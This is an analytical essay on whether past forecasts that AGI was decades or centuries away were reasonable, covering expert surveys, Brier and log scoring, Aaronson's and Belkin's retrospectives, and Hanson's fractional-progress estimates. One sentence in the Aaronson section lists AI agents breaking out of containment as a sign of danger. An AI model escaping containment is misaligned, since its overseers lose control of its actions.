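# Were forecasts that AGI was decades or centuries away reasonable?

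## Which forecasts are in question and how a forecast not yet due can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine, so far hypothetical, that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), describes how AI research moved quickly from its beginnings in the 1950s to promises of human-level machines within a few decades. Those promises failed, and for most people in the field general intelligence became a distant guiding idea. Many researchers and commentators said it would take fifty years or a century, or would never come, and some called the subject science fiction.

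Forecasts that AGI was decades or centuries away are hard to judge because AGI has not arrived and most of the forecast dates have not passed. Machines can now write essays, build software and prove theorems, but hardly anyone had asked the people who put AGI far off when they expected such machines. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, from 2012 and 2013, asked about promising lines of research and about machines that could do most human jobs, but about nothing in between. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says that most of these milestones had not, as far as its author knew, been forecast before. A forecast of 2100 for AGI therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the person expected the systems of 2026 or would have thought them absurd.

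### The dates

Five collections of forecasts, made between 2012 and 2023, give a fair picture of what people in the field believed.

Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. To avoid loaded words, they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

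AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but gave it a stricter definition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 survey, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated the question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and again in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the three results together. All three surveys went to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that nothing badly disrupted science in the meantime. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints the full wording.

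The fifth collection is much smaller. For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 well-known researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. Five declined to guess. Of the 18 who answered, only two did so on the record: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200.

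| Forecasts | Who took part | What had to exist | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Unaided machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| Ford's book, 2018 | 18 prominent AI figures | "Human-level AI", with no further definition | no figure | 2099 (average guess) |
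| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 |

A few things about these numbers matter later. Müller and Bostrom's definition is easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts one, so other things being equal it should yield earlier dates. Each AI Impacts respondent saw only some of the questions, and the HLMI dates rest on 259 responses in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The 2022 figure first appeared as 2059, and small corrections to the data and code moved it to 2060. (Asking about occupations instead of tasks pushes the dates decades later, a wording effect that the table leaves out.)

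The headline years also come from different arithmetic. Müller and Bostrom took the middle answer. AI Impacts had each respondent supply three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, and averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that HLMI exists by year $t$, and the headline date is the year in which the average $F(t)$ reaches 50%. It need not be any individual's own estimate. The average curve is wide partly because individuals were unsure and partly because they disagreed, sometimes wildly. In 2016 the curve for respondents whose first degree was from Asia crossed 50% after 30 years, and the curve for those from North America after 74. Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed just as much. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, and seven people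 answered "never".

Ford's group was the most pessimistic. Seven of its 18 guesses put AGI a century or more away, and four put it in 2040 or earlier. Ford noted that the average was pessimistic compared with other surveys, most of which had given results between 2040 and 2050.

### Three claims that get lumped together

People who talk about "the experts who said AGI was ages away" usually have one of three very different claims in mind.

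One kind of forecast is a survey median some decades ahead, with a wide spread around it. The 2016 respondents as a group gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 and a 10% chance of arriving within the first nine years, which is not a small chance for a machine better than every human worker at every task. They never said as a group that AGI would not arrive before 2061, though newspaper readers take the date to mean that.

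Another is the confident claim that AGI is a very long way off, a century or more in the full-blooded version. The best evidence that serious people held something like it comes from a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, whose organisers gave the results to Müller and Bostrom. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Because the question was about the *earliest* date, those hundred answers leave no room for a surprise in 2030. (A voter could still plead that "every other aspect of human intelligence" asks for more than HLMI does, and this would be a fair plea.)

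Ford's late guesses are harder to classify. Brooks's 2200 sounds like the confident claim, but Ford asked only for a 50% date, and a 50% date says nothing about the spread. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone with a 50% date of 2200 thinks AGI equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of seeing it within the 12 years from 2018 to 2030 is then

$$1-2^{-12/182}\approx 4.5\%$$

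That is low but well above zero. You can tell whether a person who says 2200 has ruled out 2030 only by looking at what else they said.

The last claim is "science fiction", and it contains no date at all. Müller and Bostrom ran their poll partly because some people were worried about powerful machines within decades while others ignored the matter or dismissed it in just those words. In practice the phrase means that AGI isn't worth planning for. That can be turned into a probability. If preparing costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$ should AGI come, preparing pays when

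$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of AGI within the period the preparations cover. If the loss is fifty times the cost, preparing is worthwhile at anything above 2%. (This assumes that the preparations would actually work, which one might well doubt.) Defence planners already reason roughly like this. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out, planners develop responses to consequential contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

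So calling AGI "science fiction" is a stronger claim than giving a late median date. A person can accept a median of 2061 and still think that planning should start now, particularly since Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The "science fiction" claim was wrong if the evidence at the time made AGI likely enough to justify action, even if AGI never arrives.

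### What machines can do in late 2026

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described leading systems as competent across coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a success rate of about half. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Sarma and colleagues also had language models write most of their report's prose, then spent much effort removing errors, including citations of papers that did not exist. By December 2026 the best systems had surpassed those results. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

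None of this is generally agreed to be AGI, partly because the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require a match for the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to measure AGI by dividing human cognition into ten domains and scoring a machine on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. It is hard to tell from such scores how far away AGI is, because a machine that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to it or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. No machine of 2026 meets the AI Impacts definition, though, because "every task" includes surgery and folding laundry.

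### Judging a forecast that has not come due

A forecast not yet due can first be judged by the probability it gave to early arrival. Suppose that AGI, by the AI Impacts definition, appears in 2030. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, and a straight line between those two points gives about 16% by 2030. A fair die lands on six about as often, and a single six doesn't show that a die is loaded. AGI in 2030 would therefore not refute the 2016 survey, but it would refute a forecast of "certainly not this century", which puts the chance at zero.

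A forecast that hasn't been ruled out can still do worse than another. Suppose a second forecaster had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, compared with the 2016 respondents' 16%. If AGI arrives by then, a reader who had trusted both equally should now trust the second forecaster about three times as much as the respondents. If it doesn't, the reader should favour the respondents by a factor of about 1.7, because they gave that outcome 84% and the second forecaster gave it 50%. The same rule applies to people who expect AGI early, and anyone certain of AGI by 2030 will be proved wrong if that year ends without it.

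Some of the early dates in these forecasts have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and the 2016 group gave a 10% chance by 2025. It had not arrived by either date, so each group had given 90% to what happened. This counts slightly in their favor, since one event is little evidence of how well anyone forecasts. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. The most common answer, given by a quarter of them, was "more than fifty years", which was correct because computers had not reached that level by 2022.

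A single event can't settle much, so we should also look at the forecaster's record on questions that have been answered. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about twenty of every hundred events they rate at 20% should occur. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because if half of the events in some set happen, a person who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events are more likely.

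The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In a made-up example, Ann gives a 60% chance that a machine will write a good school essay by some date, and Ben gives 5%. If the machine manages it, Ann scores $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$ and Ben, who was confident and wrong, scores $(0.05-1)^2\approx 0.90$. If it fails, Ann scores 0.36 and Ben scores close to 0.

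Forecasters get the best Brier score, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose ten unlikely things might happen and one of them does. A forecaster who gave each 10% scores $(0.81+9\times 0.01)/10=0.09$, only slightly better than the 0.10 scored by one who gave each 0%. The Brier score therefore barely separates "unlikely" from "impossible" on rare events, which is a weakness when judging AGI forecasts because that is the difference between a long median and a flat dismissal. A harsher rule uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that rule, 16% gives a penalty of about 1.8, while 0% gives an infinite penalty that no later run of good forecasts can offset.

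Neither score can yet be applied to forecasts of AGI. The AI Impacts surveys and, more recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also asked about nearer milestones, and those forecasts can be scored. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

A forecast that is not yet due can still be judged by its reasoning, which may prove wrong long before the forecast date. In 2016, AI Impacts tried a method borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. Each respondent said how long they had worked in their part of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a fifth of the distance covered in ten years would, at the same pace, expect to wait another forty. This method may be crude, but if the area reaches human level after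 only five more years, we will know the reasoning was wrong without waiting for the forecast date. A forecast that gives only a year, such as "2068", can't be checked this way. Several of Ford's interviewees said that an unknown number of obstacles lay ahead, which supports a wide range of dates better than it supports any particular year.

A forecast should also be judged by what the forecaster could have known. The much-cited studies showing that language models improve in a regular way as computing power grows date from 2020 and later, so respondents in 2016 can't be faulted for not using them. Respondents in the summer of 2022 did have these studies, but their 50% date was only one year different from the 2016 date. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. On these figures, the 2022 forecast looks harder to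 defend than the 2016 one, although the two dates are almost identical.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it is a particular problem here because it can work in both directions. If AGI arrives in 2030, a forecast of 2061 will look foolish and many people will remember having known better. The same will happen to Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 if progress stalls for twenty years. In both cases, the outcome will influence a judgment that should rest on what was visible beforehand.

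The best way to guard against hindsight is to check a record made at the time. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data are behind most of what machines can do in 2026, so their success can now seem to have been easy to predict. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which lines of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and let them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Neural networks came fourth, with 40%, and large datasets sixth, with 36%, just behind faster computers. More than one in six respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim".

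## The case that long forecasts were reasonable when they were made

Defenders of the long forecasts make two main arguments. The first is that nobody knew how to build AGI or how much was missing, so as far as anyone could tell, it might take centuries. The second is that researchers had seen slow progress in their own fields, and projecting that pace forward gives a distant date. These arguments are in tension, because if nobody knew how much was missing, there was no trend worth projecting.

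### Aaronson's "thousands of years"

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave the best-documented admission of ignorance in a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI and argued the opposite case in a 2017 essay on AI forecasting. Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but he was radically unsure how long it would take. His uncertainty was "in the exponent", and thousands of years seemed plausible to him. He repeated this when Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief.

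In December 2023, people worried about AI dug up the remark and ridiculed it. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admitted that he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would transform civilisation within a decade or so. He then gave arguments in his own defence.

Aaronson began with Yudkowsky, who hadn't foreseen the route to powerful AI either. Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, but instead engineers made neural networks bigger and the networks kept getting better. Aaronson could therefore say he was right to doubt the key. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky but a weak defence of the remark, because someone who wanted to prepare for powerful AI in 2009 would have gained more from being right about the urgency than about the method.

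Aaronson also argued that most AI experts, like almost everyone else, failed to predict what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards. He had taken several AI courses between 1998 and 2003 and knew what the experts thought. (Two well-known AI researchers, Ernie Davis and Peter Norvig, conceded in reply that their own predictions had been poor.) The few who got it right, notably Ray Kurzweil, also forecast events such as a "Singularity", a runaway transformation driven by machine intelligence, around 2045. These dates seemed to Aaronson too absurdly precise to have come from any sound method. It was reasonable for an outsider to trust the experts over someone whose dates were suspiciously exact. But the flaws in Kurzweil's argument for 2045 were not evidence for a date as late as 4000.

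Aaronson's third point is much better. Even with hindsight, he knew of no principle from which he should have predicted the outcome. Researchers still don't understand why deep learning works well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which size of network, and they have learned almost everything by experiment. If no argument available in 2009 led to the right answer, it's hard to blame anyone for missing it.

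Aaronson's list also includes an idea he had in 2014, that someone should be able to build a far better chatbot than Eugene Goostman, a crude conversation program then in the news, by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, assumed they had a good reason, and dropped the idea. So the central idea behind the systems of the 2020s had occurred to a thoughtful outsider six years before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Plenty of ideas that sound this simple fail, so this hardly means he should have forecast its success. But although he offered the example as part of the defence, it weakens the claim that nobody could have seen anything coming.

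During the pandemic Aaronson saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was close. He changed his mind sharply and took a two-year position at OpenAI working on safety, while people told him that GPT-3 was no advance on the chatbots of the 1960s. In 2023 he still didn't know what would happen next, though many of his academic colleagues were confident that language models would stall once they ran out of internet text and would never reach the highest kinds of human creativity. This doesn't improve the 2009 remark, but it does show that his ignorance was real, because he gave up the long forecast when the evidence came in. The physicist Mark Srednicki, replying to the same post, thought that Aaronson's 2009 position was still correct in 2023 and had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close, but by then the plea of ignorance was much harder to accept.

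Aaronson had meant "thousands of years, for all I know" to express total uncertainty, and he still believed that no trend in 2009 would have let anyone reliably predict a date for AGI. But he decided that he had been wrong to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change and not from people who predicted that life would go on as before. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

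A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will take somewhere between 10 and 10,000 years and has no idea of the order of magnitude. The forecaster then gives one third to 10–100 years, one third to 100–1,000 and one third to 1,000–10,000. If $T$ is the wait in years, the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(T\le t)=\frac{\log_{10}(t/10)}{3}\qquad\text{for } 10\le t\le 10{,}000$$

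If a forecaster thinks AGI is between 10 and 10,000 years away and spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, the median wait is about 316 years, and there is a one-in-three chance of waiting more than a thousand. The chance of AGI within 50 years is still 23%. The range is invented, and a different one would give different numbers, but anyone who is really uncertain about the order of magnitude has to give a fair amount of probability to short waits. In 2009 it was reasonable to believe that AGI could be thousands of years away, but only if one also believed that it could be thirty years away, which people often leave out.

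By September 2026 Aaronson had stopped defending the remark. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled what even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted twenty years earlier as signs that it was time to panic. These included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving one of the Clay Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model had just settled the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, building on an approach that human mathematicians had pioneered. Aaronson concluded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he had been wrong. A long forecast is much easier to defend if the forecaster can say what would overturn it. But Aaronson was recalling these conditions two decades later, and people tend to remember themselves as more open-minded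 than they were.

### What learning theory implied about large networks

Aaronson asked his readers whether, in 2010, they had foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, answered "Of course not". He said theorists then thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory implied that such progress was impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future. Radically new methods, they thought, might take a hundred years or a thousand. Aaronson had only lacked a reason for optimism. Belkin's defence is stronger because the theory gave him a positive reason for pessimism.

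The theory starts from overfitting, a familiar problem in fitting curves. If ten points lie roughly along a line, a straight line drawn through them will miss most of them slightly but predict an eleventh point quite well. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it may swing wildly between them because it has fitted the noise in the data as well as the pattern.

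A neural network is a very flexible curve of this sort. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and training means changing them until the network's answers match the examples. Theorists wanted to know how well a trained network would do on examples it had never seen. Leaving out constants and minor terms, their standard results looked like this:

$$\text{error on new examples}\;\le\;\text{error on training examples}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

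Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many different patterns the network can fit. For ordinary neural networks, $d$ grows at least about as fast as the number of parameters. The formula gives a useful guarantee only when $n$ is much larger than $d$, so textbooks advised keeping the network small relative to the data. A machine with anything like human abilities would presumably need an enormous $d$, and therefore more examples than anyone could collect.

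AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.2 million images. It beat its rivals easily, but the formula gave no useful guarantee that it would work. With those numbers, the formula's upper limit on the error rate is $\sqrt{50}\approx 7$, or 700%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

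The theorems were correct, but they misled people because they cover the worst case, in which the data can be arbitrarily difficult, whereas photographs and sentences are full of regularities that a network can learn. Also, $d$ counts every pattern that a network could fit, while the usual training methods tend to find fairly simple ones. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which a network's error on new examples often rises as the network grows, until it is just large enough to memorise its training data. The error then falls again as the network gets larger still, so enlarging it further helps, contrary to the textbook advice.

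The reasoning also contained a mistake that people could have noticed without new experiments. The formula sets an upper limit on the error. When that limit is 700%, the theory makes no prediction, but many people still concluded that large networks would fail. Aaronson found a similar mistake in his own reasoning. In both cases, people treated the lack of an argument for success as an argument for failure.

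Belkin concluded that theorists had greatly overestimated both their understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence, but he still doubted that anyone could have foreseen the progress. He was recalling his views of 2010 thirteen years later, but people looking back usually remember having known, so an expert who says he had no idea is fairly believable. His account is a good defence of forecasts made in 2009 or 2010, but it quickly becomes weaker for later ones. Networks of a size the theory had ruled out started winning competitions in 2012, and anyone who still relied on the theory after that did so even though practice had visibly contradicted it.

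### How AGI can stay 35 years away

A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted date keeps moving back, as in the joke that AGI has been thirty years away for sixty years.

Suppose that AGI depends on a discovery nobody can see coming, and that each year brings a 2% chance of it. The chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(T\le t)=1-0.98^{\,t}$$

If the chance of AGI is a constant 2% a year, the chance that it has arrived is 49.7% after 34 years and 50.7% after 35, so the median wait is about 35 years. If ten years pass without AGI, the chance for the next year is still 2%, and the median wait is still about 35 years. A forecaster who said "35 years" in 1990, 2000 and 2010 could therefore have been reasoning well each time. A long run without AGI wouldn't count much against the 2% estimate either. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1956, when the field got its name,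 to 2026 without AGI is about 24%.

Each year without AGI should have some effect on the forecast of anyone who isn't sure of the 2%. If a forecaster in 1956 thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, and learned nothing over the next seventy years except that AGI hadn't arrived, the probability of the higher rate would fall to about 22%, because such a long wait is far more likely at the lower rate. So the failure of the early promises gave people some reason to push their forecasts back. An unchanging "35 years" makes sense only for someone who has learned nothing about the rate, and people learned a great deal else in those seventy years, especially in the last fifteen.

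The constant-chance forecaster has a harder time defending indifference. At 2% a year, the chance of AGI within ten years is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$$

If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median wait is 35 years, AGI has an 18% chance of arriving in the next decade. That chance stays the same for each new decade until AGI arrives, and the most likely year of arrival is always the next one. Preparations that cost a fiftieth of the loss are worthwhile above a 2% chance, and 18% is nine times that. For the ten-year chance to fall below 2%, the median wait would have to be more than 340 years. Anyone who took a 35-year forecast as a reason to ignore AGI was therefore making a mistake, even if the forecast itself was well founded.

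### Hanson's objection to a constant chance

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, put AGI at least a century away, perhaps several, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He thought that assuming a constant yearly chance would make early AGI look too likely. For example, an average wait of two centuries would become a 1-in-200 chance every year, and half a percent for next year is high enough to worry about. Hanson said that this figure was right only if AGI would arrive in one large advance, and he expected a long series of small improvements.

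Two people can agree that AGI will take 200 years on average and still disagree widely about the chance of getting it in the next 20, depending on how many discoveries they think it needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that it needs one discovery, with a 1-in-200 chance each year. The chance of having AGI within 20 years is then almost 10%. If it needs four discoveries, one after another, each taking 50 years on average, the average total is still 200 years, but the chance drops below 0.1%. With ten discoveries averaging 20 years each, it is about one in nine million.

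Hanson had evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, which he took to mean that most of the value lies in many modest contributions. From about 1800, the performance of the best locomotives also improved mostly by small amounts. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was a large advance, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also thought that intelligence consists mostly of many tools, none of them fully general.

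Large language models fit this picture badly. As engineers trained networks to predict text, the networks got better at translation, summarising, programming and answering questions all at once. Anyone who expected each ability to need its own long series of inventions would have been surprised. Hanson could correctly reply that the networks depended on decades of small improvements in chips, software and training methods. But most of those improvements had already happened or were happening together, and his low estimate of the chance of early AGI depends on many steps still to come, one after another.

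If Hanson was right about small steps, waiting was sensible too. In 2019 he compared building a research field on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought some people should work on it, and said that a dozen might be fine, or a hundred if the work was interesting for other reasons. He expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. So his position, unlike Aaronson's, supports putting off most of the work, provided he had a decent idea of how far off AGI was.

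### Asking people who had been there for twenty years

In 2016, AI Impacts borrowed Hanson's method of estimating that distance. Hanson attended a conference on uncertainty in AI, his old specialty, in the summer of 2012 and asked himself how far the field had come in twenty years compared with how far it had to go. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that it had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in those twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question and added their answers to the post.

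The calculation is short. If a field covers a share $f$ of the distance in 20 years and keeps going at that pace, the whole journey takes

$$\frac{20}{f}\ \text{years, of which}\ \frac{20}{f}-20\ \text{are left}$$

If AI research made 5% of the progress needed for human-level AI in 20 years, the rest would take another 380 years at the same rate. If it made 10%, the rest would take 180 years, and if it made 20%, 80 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

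| Expert and year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and others, 2012 | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
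| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 380 |
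| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

(Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.)

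Hanson's method has several strengths. He asked people about work they knew in detail, and he told them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out whatever had gone well since. The dates people give in the usual surveys shift by decades when the question is about jobs instead of tasks. Hanson preferred his respondents' answers because, he told AI Impacts, people thinking about something distant and abstract neglect the messy details, while a person who has worked on the same problems for twenty years remembers every one that is still unsolved.

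But the column for changes of pace shows no reports of acceleration up to the end of 2012. Three of the experts who answered in 2015 and 2016 reported it, and all three placed it in the years since about 2011, when deep learning took off. A steady pace was a fair summary of what Hanson had heard by 2012. By 2016 his list contained evidence against it, but he was still using the estimate in 2019.

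### What happens if the pace picks up

The steady pace matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a field has averaged $f/20$ of the distance per year, and that from now on its pace doubles every ten years. The time left, $t$, is then

$$t=10\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2(1-f)\ln 2}{f}\right)$$

| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the pace doubles every ten years |
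|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 71 |
| 5% | 380 | 48 |
| 10% | 180 | 38 |
| 20% | 80 | 27 |

If the pace doubles every ten years, the 380 years for an expert who says 5% shrink to about 48, or to 39 if the doubling was already under way during the twenty years the expert looked back on. Forty-eight years from 2012 is 2060, the same date that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2022. Doubling also makes the experts' percentages matter much less. Forecasts based on 1% and 20% are 1,900 years apart at a steady pace, but only 44 years apart with doubling. Nobody had shown in 2012 that the pace would double every ten years, and it may not have done so. But a forecast of several centuries needed the pace *not* to rise for several centuries, and Hanson's only evidence was twenty years of impressions.

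A larger survey using the same method implied a much shorter timeline. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's experts with the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016. The answers from Hanson's fifteen or so experts imply a median of 372 years from 2020, based on a 5% answer given in 2012. The 107 usable answers from 2016 imply 36 years from 2020, or 2056. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, so even 36 years might be too long.

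Hanson objected that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts checked and found that experience makes a large difference. Answers from respondents with less than ten years in their area imply a timeline of 24 years from 2020, compared with 86 years for those with ten years or more and 142 for those with twenty or more. The last group had only eight people, so its figure is uncertain, but the pattern of longer timelines with more experience is clear enough.

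Acceleration could explain the gap, since a veteran's average includes earlier, slower years that a newcomer never saw. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. If the pace of a field doubles every ten years, someone who looks back over twenty years will calculate a wait about 1.6 times as long as someone who looks back over five, and the gap between the eight veterans and the newcomers is more than fivefold. The two groups may have worked in different areas, or the newcomers may have been too easily impressed, as AI Impacts allows. We can't tell from this evidence whether the veterans were wiser or just slower to notice that things had changed.

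### The growth in computing power

A different criticism of Hanson's method goes after the idea of "business as usual". In the twenty years before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about 1,000. A forecast that assumes twenty more years like the last twenty, and then another twenty, also assumes that the growth continues. Over 372 years that means

$$1000^{372/20}\approx 10^{56}$$

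times as much computing power. A more careful estimate, which treats economic growth and the falling price of computing separately, gives about $10^{53}$. Both numbers are absurd. They go far beyond what physics would allow a computer of the ordinary kind to do with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, and they dwarf any plausible estimate of the computation that went into the evolution of human beings. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, it can't possibly require that much.

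Hanson's experts may have been measuring something that grows like savings. If you put $1,000 in a fund that grows by 10% a year and aim for a million, after 48 years you have about $100,000, a tenth of your goal. Hanson's method would give a total of about 480 years, but you reach the million after about 72, because most of the money comes at the end. If the inputs to AI research grow exponentially, "5% of the way" may likewise be much closer to the finish than it sounds. Chimpanzees would probably also have looked far short of human-level, yet people evolved from something like them with less than a tenfold increase in brain size.

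In 2012, a sensible person could have replied that computing power might not be what was missing. If nobody knew how to build AGI, a computer of any size would be useless, and the calculation with $10^{56}$ would prove nothing. This became harder to argue as researchers kept getting new abilities from larger networks with fairly modest design changes.

Hanson himself doesn't treat calendar time as what counts. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a blog post from about 2023, he assumes that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy. Falling birth rates will shrink the population, he argues, and then the economy, until innovation grinds to a halt, perhaps for centuries. If the economy doubles every $D$ years while it grows and halves every $H$ years once it shrinks, then all the innovation of the shrinking period equals what continued growth would have brought in

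$$D\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right)\ \text{years}$$

With $D$ at about 24 years, $H$ at 60 and the decline starting in 30 years, about 73 years' worth of innovation remains. Other values of $H$ give between 58 and 92. Hanson wrote that it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by this deadline. His own 2012 figures imply that it would be harder than that, since a typical field needed another 180 to 380 years' worth of innovation. Either he had become more hopeful about AI than those figures justify, or he was understating the difficulty.

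### Checking the subfields

Hanson recorded his experts' names and fields, so anyone can compare their estimates with what happened next. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning 5% of the way to human level, and ten more years at the same pace should have brought it to 7.5%. She had worked on puzzles in which you see one string of letters change into another and have to change a third in the same way. In about 2023, a critic gave ten such puzzles to OpenAI's language model and got nine good answers. Claire Cardie's 20% for language processing should have become 30%, but by then it had become difficult to write down a language task that models did clearly worse than people.

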